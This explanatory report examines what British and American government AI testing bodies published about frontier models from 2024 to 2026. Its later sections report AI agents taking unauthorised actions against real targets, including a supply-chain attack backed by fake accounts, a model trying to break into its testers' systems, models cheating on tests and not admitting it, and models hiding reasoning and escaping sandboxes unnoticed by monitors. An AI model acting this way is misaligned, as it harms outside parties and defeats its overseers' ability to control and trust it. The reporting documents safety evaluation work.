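# Public disclosure of government tests of frontier AI models under a national-security mandate

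## Who tests frontier AI models for governments, and what did they publish before 2025?

Two government bodies, one British and one American, test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They assess whether a model could help someone break into computers or make a weapon, and whether the developer's protections against misuse work. Many of the tests are pre-deployment tests, run before the developer releases the model. In 2025 both governments redefined this testing as national-security work. The British body went on publishing results, while the White House halted the American body's public reports in June 2026. Judging whether the change reduced what the public learns requires comparing later disclosures with what the two bodies published before the security mandate, which was a handful of documents from 2024.

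### The two institutes

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's first tests to the same month. The institute began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the prime minister divided that department's work among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The mission statement on the institute's official page, the UK government's *AI Security Institute*, does not mention the public and says the institute's mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed ...".

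The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in the same month of 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards.

Both institutes depend on developers' goodwill. The American mandate has always described testing as voluntary, and when the two institutes tested models together in 2024, they said they had a limited period of access before each release. Because the institutes also need developers to give them access to the next model, developers may have some say over what the institutes publish.

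The British renaming came first. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But the institute gained a criminal misuse team, which it would run with the Home Office, and closer ties to the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. The government also ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech.

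Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. He acknowledged that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and promised to keep both Houses informed. Ministers made a written statement to both Houses on the same day, as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. The text of the statement, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2025), includes a promise to share the institute's research with allies. Neither the press release nor the letter includes a promise to publish test results.

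The American change followed on 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A few days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a different name and an early draft press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but the statement also made national security the reason for testing. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical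 weapons. It would also assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries.

Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, interpreted the new name as a shift away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation and speed. The list of tasks partly supports this interpretation. The Biden administration had also wanted tests of how far a model could act on its own and of risks to civil rights, and Lutnick mentioned neither. But the core of cyber, biological and chemical testing remained, and Lutnick announced no restriction on publishing.

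In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its second change of name. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, described how NASA was hurrying to carry out an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence". NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the tasks of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Control of the centre may be shifting, however. In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to that report, Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier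 to co-manage the centre.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with, or carry out, a seriously harmful task. The usual form in cybersecurity is a capture-the-flag challenge. The tester hides a random string, the flag, in a target computer system, gives the model a command line and some hacking tools, and checks whether it can retrieve the string. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) printed a typical British prompt in their joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. In it, the testers give the model the web address where the flag is hidden and ask whether it can find the flag, but they don't explain how to break in.

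Safeguards are the refusals, filters and other measures that a developer adds to stop misuse. Evaluators test them by asking the model for help with something harmful and noting whether it refuses. They then repeat the request inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the refusal, and count how often the model complies. Careful evaluators also check that the jailbroken model still answers competently, since incorrect instructions do less harm.

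A behaviour evaluation tests what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. In September 2026, for example, UK AISI published simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks that no one had authorised. These attacks tamper with software that other people's software relies on. GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. The governments' 2024 publications covered capabilities and safeguards but included no behaviour evaluations.

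All these results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Readers who see only a low score cannot tell whether the model is weak or the testers put too little effort into elicitation.

### Degrees of disclosure and kinds of secrecy

A government can therefore disclose different amounts about the same test. It can confirm only that the test took place, or give a headline finding, such as that the safeguards failed. It can publish scores for a named model, which let people compare products and track a model across versions. If it also describes its methods, outside scientists can judge whether the testers tried hard enough, and if it releases the test tasks, they can run the test again. These disclosures need not come in this order. In its first publication, UK AISI explained its methods at length but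 withheld the models' names.

The public is also only one possible audience for the findings, and seldom the first to see them. In 2024 the institutes gave their findings to the developer before release. Other agencies saw some of the work, and the allied government also saw some in joint tests. A legislature may get less than any of them. In his letter, Kyle promised Parliament updates on the institute's work, but these need not contain results.

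Governments withhold information about their tests for different reasons. Withheld information is anything a government has not published, whether or not a rule forbids publication. Classified information is what a government has formally marked as secret because its disclosure would damage national security. Commercially confidential information belongs to the developer, who may share details of training or of an unfixed weakness on condition that the tester keeps them private. Agencies also withhold some information to protect the tests themselves. UK AISI wrote many of its hacking tasks privately, partly to keep them out of the data on which developers train their models, where a model could learn the answers. When an agency leaves a gap in a report without explanation, an outsider usually cannot tell which of these reasons applies.

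### What the institutes published in 2024

UK AISI published the first results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. They covered five models already in public use, which the institute called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and came from an exercise in April, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that the results were partial and that nobody outside the institute knew which models or versions it had used.

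The institute put more than 600 privately written chemistry and biology questions to the models and to human experts, who had up to an hour per question and could search the web. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. The best models solved more than half of a set of hacking challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. The models labelled Purple and Blue finished between 20 and 40 per cent of short software tasks and none of the long ones. When the institute used its own simple attacks to get around safeguards, every model it tested this way complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five tries. Green complied with up to 28 per cent of the private harmful questions without any attack.

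Customers had no way to find out which product was Green, but UK AISI sent each developer detailed findings on its own model. The institute also said that its work offered no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe".

In October and November, the British, American and Singaporean institutes ran a trial test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used public benchmarks that NIST reported were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones. The aim was to practise joint testing, so the scores are little evidence of what governments were willing to disclose about a model's dangers.

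The two joint pre-deployment reports went much further. The institutes published the first, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic had released the model. They published the second, on OpenAI's o1, on 18 December, 13 days after its release. In both cases the developer had the findings before release. The public could use the reports to judge a model already on sale, but got them too late to comment on whether it should be released.

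For each model the institutes issued a short summary and a long technical report. The main scores, from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and the technical reports, are these:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best model compared | o1 | Best model compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
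| UK: hacking tasks, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking tasks, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the hacking rows, a model gets credit for a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. An apprentice on the British scale has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. Scores in the machine-learning row range from zero (no improvement) to 100 per cent (the most that humans have achieved).

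The technical reports give the results behind these averages. For o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published every model's success rate on each of the 40 public challenges. o1 solved one cryptography problem, which took the first human team 42 minutes, in all ten attempts, while no other model solved it in any. The institutes also described the tools, the number of steps they allowed, the statistical uncertainty and their difficulties with elicitation. The early version of o1 had trouble using software tools, so the staff adapted their set-up to help it recover from errors. Even then, UK AISI declined to estimate the upper limit of the model's hacking ability.

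This much detail lets outsiders catch mistakes that a one-line summary would hide. The o1 report puts the model's score on the British apprentice-level hacking tasks at 46 per cent in the opening summary of the hacking results, but at 36 per cent in the results section. NIST's web summary also gives 36 per cent. The best comparison model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 46 per cent, so o1 either matched it or trailed it by ten points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 36 per cent at the same level a month earlier, when the set held 14 tasks instead of 13. With so few tasks, small changes can shift the percentages a lot.

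The findings on Claude's safeguards were the least favourable to a developer. UK AISI took an attack it had built for the previous version of the model and used it unchanged on the new one. The model complied with 77.8 per cent of requests from a public set of harmful requests on the first try, and with 97.8 per cent within five tries. The attack did not make the model noticeably less capable, as its accuracy on a separate set of benign science questions fell only from 60.6 to 60.1 per cent. The institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. US AISI got a similar result using mostly public jailbreaks.

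The institutes published these findings about a named product but withheld the wording of the attacks, which they identified by labels such as "Known Attack #1". They did publish the instructions for the American automated grader, the AI model that scored how helpful each harmful answer was. In 2024, both governments were thus willing to embarrass a cooperating company by disclosing a weakness that still existed, but they did so in a way that gave attackers little help in exploiting it.

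The largest omission was in biology. UK AISI took part in the biological testing of both models, but in both reports it stated only that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". US AISI published its biology results, but it had used a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research and had not tested knowledge of biological weapons. In May, UK AISI had published biology scores for models identified only by colour, but it withheld its scores when the reports named the models. It gave no reason for this, but it may have feared telling malicious users which product to choose, or it may have run more sensitive tests by then.

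Other gaps were smaller. Thirty-two of the 47 British hacking tasks were private, and the institutes described only a sample. The o1 exercise did not test safeguards, and the tested version lacked some protections that OpenAI planned for the public release. In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that either model was safe or fit for release.

### Classified testing planned before the renamings

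The Biden administration planned both unclassified and classified testing, and the American reports came from the unclassified part. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (24 October 2024) put US AISI in charge of voluntary, unclassified pre-deployment testing for the whole government. It directed other agencies to build up "complementary voluntary classified testing".

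The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, had the same time to prepare tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Biden removed nuclear risk entirely from US AISI's responsibilities. He gave the agencies 210 days to produce a plan for classified evaluations of chemical and biological threats.

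Biden also told agencies to pass their test results to US AISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. US AISI was to give feedback to the model's developer, to the president's national security adviser and to other agencies where appropriate, and to send the president a summary of its findings at least once a year. In section 3.3 of the memorandum, which covers testing, Biden told agencies to issue guidance to developers but did not tell them to publish test results.

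In November 2024 US AISI set up a taskforce on national-security testing with the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and the National Institutes of Health (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). A month later, specialists from the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency reviewed transcripts of o1's hacking attempts for the public report. The report was still published, so the involvement of security agencies alone is a poor explanation for a later lack of published results.

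President Donald Trump rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum in June 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). By then CAISI had been working for a year under Lutnick's instructions, which also limited it to leading unclassified evaluations. The formal division between unclassified and classified testing had hardly changed since 2024. The institutes had published their results as a matter of practice. Section 3.3 did not require them to, so an administration could end publication without repealing anything in that section.

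## What has the UK institute published since it became a security body?

UK AISI had no duty to publish test results either, but it published more after its renaming in February 2025 than before. Its blog lists about 25 posts from the year before the change and about 70 from the 20 months after it. The count is only a rough guide, because many of the newer posts announce partnerships or free software for other testers. After the o1 report of December 2024, the institute devoted no post to a named commercial model until November 2025, and the blog lists no further joint pre-deployment report with the Americans on an American model.

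The table gives the main test results since the renaming.

| Published | Subject | Models identified | What the institute disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Behaviour evaluations | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release Opus 4.5 | Findings |
| December 2025 | Two years of tests | Mostly pooled | Scores, outline of methods |
| Spring 2026 | Cyber capability | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | Findings, comparison with earlier models |
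| July 2026 | Cyber capability of downloadable models | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Estimated lag behind closed models |
| July 2026 | Cheating in cyber tests | Most by name | Rates by model, methods, quotations from models |
| August 2026 | Incident during a test | Claude Mythos 5 and others | Test conditions, number of affected runs |
| September 2026 | Unauthorised attacks in simulations | GPT-6 Astra | Comparison with earlier OpenAI models |
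| October 2026 | Investigation of the incident | Claude Mythos 5 and others | Methods, findings |
| December 2026 | How easily monitors can catch a model | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos 5.2, one code name | Scores, methods |

### Two years of results without names

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, combines results from the institute's tests of more than 30 models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as the institute's first public overview of the most advanced systems.

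In UK AISI's cyber tests, models finished just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level hacking tasks on average in early 2024 and half by late 2025. During 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks at the level of a professional with more than ten years' experience. It also estimated how long each task would take a human expert. The length of task that models complete half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, success rates rose from 5 to 60 per cent in two years, although the institute had seen no model try this unprompted.

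The biology results are more surprising, because the institute had refused to publish any in its two joint reports of 2024. People with doctorates in biology or similar experience scored 38 per cent on its open-ended biology questions, and the best models beat that baseline by up to 60 per cent. The institute also asked people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with a group that had only the internet. Staff checked a selection of AI-written instructions in a laboratory.

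So the institute was willing to tell the public that AI helps novices with dangerous biology, but not which product helps most. As in May 2024, it may have feared pointing malicious users to a particular model.

UK AISI gave a different reason for leaving out names in the Trends Report: it wanted to "illustrate high-level trends", not compare models or developers. The omission matters most in the findings on safeguards. The institute compared two unnamed models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. But the institute had also found that protection varies between models, and it had broken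 the safeguards of every system it tested. Without the names, outsiders can't tell whether the pair was typical or the harder model was an exception.

### Named models and hacking

In 2026 the institute resumed naming models, mainly in cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview continued the trend of improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and did significantly better than its predecessors on multi-step attack simulations, in which a model must carry an intrusion through a series of stages. A few weeks later the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested and the second to finish one of these simulations from beginning to end.

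In July the institute published results on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The same month, the institute and the American centre published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another open-weight model.

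The institute publicly named the products that were best at hacking, even though hacking is the capability closest to the security agencies' work and the one that one would expect a security body to stop publishing about first.

The institute also became more open about how models behave. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports how often models break the rules of the institute's hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the computer that runs the test. An AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions and marked violations, and staff compared its verdicts with examples they had found by hand. Because the monitor misses some cases, the institute treats the reported rates as lower bounds. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not cheat more often, and the institute inferred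 that training methods affect cheating more than ability does.

When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. Cheating can inflate capability scores, since a model that finds the answer online looks more skilled than it is. The institute said its staff review transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them.

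The same post describes an incident that now looks like a warning. The institute had accidentally set an unnamed model an impossible task, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage, and the institute said it had since tightened its security.

### The July 2026 incident

A week after that post, on 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. AI agents working on a hacking challenge had been acting against real people and organisations. The institute's cyber testers had been giving models access to the open internet and switching off some safety filters to measure what an attacker could do with the models. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it,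 and the institute published its account on 4 August.

The institute had run the challenge 122 times with several models, and agents had taken unauthorised action against real targets in ten of those runs. The longer technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, lists 19 unauthorised actions and dates the activity to 25–28 July. It also refers to two challenges, where the institute's post mentions one. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried a supply-chain attack by submitting malicious code to an open-source project and creating fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

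The institute was candid in publishing within a week and naming the model, though this was also hard to avoid, since the model had been dealing with outsiders who might have told the story themselves. The institute then went further than it needed to by pausing its highest-risk cyber tests and explaining what it had changed. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened control of internet access, began to monitor tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them before resuming most of its testing around 1 October.

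On 23 October the institute published an investigation of the model itself. It wanted to know how far the incident came from a failure of alignment, meaning that a model does not reliably act as intended or respect its limits (UK AISI, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of the original test and ran models through them. They studied what the models did and how they reasoned, and separately asked them what the task allowed.

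In these replays, as in the incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. This was true in the replays, so the researchers examined the reasons the model gave and found them invalid. They also found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. AISI reported that telling the model the target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the attack rate. Models from other companies showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

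A developer can always answer an embarrassing test result by pointing out that the model thought it was in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that other evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, put the number of affected Mythos 5 runs at nine out of 43. If both organisations counted the same runs, all the other models together account for one affected run in 79. Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in both accounts, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) pointed out that they differ on why newer models behaved better in the replays. Either training had improved, or the newer models were better at noticing a test. The institute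 had found that newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were in a test, so the second explanation remains possible. The answer matters to customers deciding whether to trust a newer model, and they would not have known about the disagreement if only one side had published.

### Models that are harder to monitor

The most recent report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026), is about monitors, which are AI systems that watch another AI system's actions, and often its written reasoning, and step in before it does harm. In May, the institute had predicted in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, partly from 25 interviews with experts, that this kind of oversight might weaken. It then measured the relevant properties in its pre-deployment tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of these properties are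 weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. The first test measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, since a monitor can only read reasoning that is written down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In a second test, the researchers told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words.

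In the third test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The model tested was a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

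The institute cautioned that it had no figures for how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use without being told to. Even so, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is a good example of what a government tester can add to the public record. Its evidence came from unreleased models, which few outside scientists can access, and concerns a safety method that the developers themselves rely on.

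### What the institute keeps back

The institute gives an explicit reason for only some of its omissions. In the Trends Report, it withheld the details of high-risk test tasks "to prevent misuse". It also said that it had left out the results of some methods it used, and that it hoped to release more from its studies of how people use AI in the laboratory.

The institute still discloses less about individual products in biology than in any other subject. Its blog has posts devoted to the hacking ability of particular models, but none to the biological knowledge of a particular general-purpose model. Its two biology posts from October 2026 are narrower. In one, the institute found that developers can make downloadable protein models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data, but that further training may undo this. The other is about whether coding agents can rebuild a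 restricted biological tool from a published description.

Other gaps have more to do with the developers. In the December tests the institute gave the newest model only a code name, DERWENT, and did not disclose its owner, most likely because the developer had not yet announced the model. DERWENT escaped unnoticed in 32 per cent of its attempts, 凤凰网科技 reported. In the cheating study the institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of written reasoning because OpenAI had not given it full access to that reasoning. Some British findings appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models.

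### Did the new name narrow the subjects?

Critics of the renaming can correctly point out that the government ruled out work on bias when it announced the change. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that excluding bias, discrimination and wider social harms raises the question of whose concerns the institute serves. On this view, people whom a biased system treats unfairly lost an official body that might have taken up their case, and ministers made that decision without legislation from Parliament.

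Kyle promised at the renaming that the institute's work would not change. The publication list partly supports this. No title or summary from the year before the renaming mentions bias or discrimination, so the institute did not drop an existing line of published results. The public lost only work that the institute might have done later, which nobody can measure.

On wider social harms, Rost's criticism goes too far. Since the renaming, the institute has published a large study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and research in the journal *Science* on how AI persuades people. It has also studied sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Its Trends Report included a finding that over a third of British citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. One could defend the work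 on voters as national security work, and the work on AI-generated child abuse images belongs with the institute's new criminal misuse team. It is harder to see sycophancy or loneliness as security problems. The institute seems to have kept a broader agenda than its name suggests, but to have left out bias.

### Publication depends on access

Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI, rating each on a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing. Rost rated the institute's accountability adequate, crediting its published evaluations, its free testing software and scrutiny by the Commons science committee, which together were judged to give more transparency than any voluntary regime. But Rost rated the institute's power to correct as failing, because it cannot compel a developer to disclose anything, require changes to a model or stop a release. Rost also noted that when a developer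 refuses to hand over a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's judgements. "Adequate" may be generous, because Rost's own definition of accountability includes a body that can impose consequences, and the British arrangement has no such body. But the point about refusals proved accurate within months.

In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute its new model Mythos 5.1. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and that a British official had confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.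 A senior American official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, that the developers are "American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The request could deprive the institute of early access to models on general sale, but it could still test the public versions. Mythos 5.1 had no public version to test, because Anthropic had made it available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access, though no rule required him to. Otherwise, the public would have depended on Anthropic's announcement and the press for this information.

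It is difficult to say how many results went unpublished because of the request. The institute's list to late October contains no post on Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and no new cyber capability test of a named model after July. But the institute had also paused its riskiest cyber tests from August until about 1 October, which could explain the gap. The request did not end all publication about American models, since the institute published the GPT-6 Astra simulations on 28 September, four days after the Politico report.

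On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request and that American developers could again give the institute early access to their models. The Straits Times carried the news from Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately replied to Reuters. One of the models in the December report is a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which supports the Telegraph's account and shows that Anthropic, at least, was sharing unreleased models with the institute again.

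## Why did the US testing centre stop publishing reports?

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it reviewed. The White House gave no reason in its reply to the newspaper. CAISI had published three assessments of AI models in its first year, and it still published three more within four months of the Journal's story. All six covered Chinese models. It had published no report devoted to an American model since becoming CAISI.

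### Forty evaluations, three reports

*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a NIST announcement of 5 May 2026, reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not yet released. Some later accounts wrongly described these as 40 published evaluations, when the public could read only three reports.

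The series began in September 2025 with a report on DeepSeek, which CAISI announced in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in December, and its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026 (CAISI, 2026). The table also includes the reports published after the halt.

| Published | Models assessed | What CAISI reported on |
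|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, security, adoption, censorship |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, adoption, censorship |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Hacking, safeguards |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking |

Three out of 40 is a rough fraction, because the 40 may include work that CAISI's predecessor did in 2024, and one report can draw on many evaluations. For example, CAISI used results from 35 models for the main chart in the DeepSeek V4 Pro report. But that chart compares only models already released to the public, and the results missing from the record are those of pre-deployment tests.

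All three reports included American models for comparison. The DeepSeek report tested three Chinese models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. In the V4 Pro report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 32 per cent. Readers of a report on a Chinese model could therefore also learn something about how well American models hack.

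CAISI combined such scores using item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI found the values that best fit all the results and converted ability into points, with every 200 extra points tripling the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are more than ten times as high. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier.

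According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performed as well as American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public, so DeepSeek could not have selected tests that favoured its model. Correcting a developer's claims about its own product is among the most useful things a government tester can do in public.

The US government last published reports mainly about American models in late 2024, when two joint pre-deployment reports covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The closest thing since then in NIST's list of CAISI's posts is a 2025 notice about collaborating with leading American developers. Reports on American models therefore stopped almost 18 months before the reported halt.

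The agreements CAISI announced in May 2026 suggest that it did not expect to resume such reports. It had signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions. NIST wrote that the agreements supported information-sharing, voluntary improvements to products and a clear understanding of AI "in government", but did not list informing the public as a purpose. Developers often supplied models with weakened safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

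### What is known about the halt

The public account of the halt comes from one Journal article, which relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the article, which said officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. Trump had signed the order a week earlier to set up a voluntary review of new models before release. The Journal named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. His office later made the September request to withhold new models from UK AISI.

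Accounts of the instruction's scope differ. Gizmodo described a pause in public reports on CAISI's model reviews. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. A pause would end once the new review system was running, while an order to stop might not. An order about "leading" models might also leave CAISI free to publish reports on Chinese models that trail them. Both accounts rely on the same Journal article, so neither independently confirms the other. Neither includes the instruction's wording, and neither mentions a ban on guidance or research into methods.

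The Journal reported that the instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Anthropic had at first given Mythos only to selected companies and organisations so that they could look for security flaws. It released a public version with extra safeguards in the same week as the Journal's story. Gizmodo did not report that CAISI was about to publish anything on Mythos, or that an official had named the model as the reason for the halt.

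Protecting information about Claude Mythos Preview would also be a weak reason for the halt. UK AISI had already published its findings on the model's hacking ability that spring, and CAISI itself published scores for the model in July, five weeks after the reported instruction.

Rivalry between agencies may explain the timing better. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much of the work the public should see. The Journal judged the executive order a win for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, while some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. If other agencies were about to decide which findings to share and with whom, a public report from CAISI could have pre-empted that decision. That would explain a pause during the changeover, but the explanation is inferred from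 unnamed officials' accounts of the dispute.

The only on-the-record comment came from Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, who told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies. She neither confirmed nor explained the instruction. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing its results with other agencies, so on their account the government would still have the information that the halt kept from the public.

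### The reports that still came out

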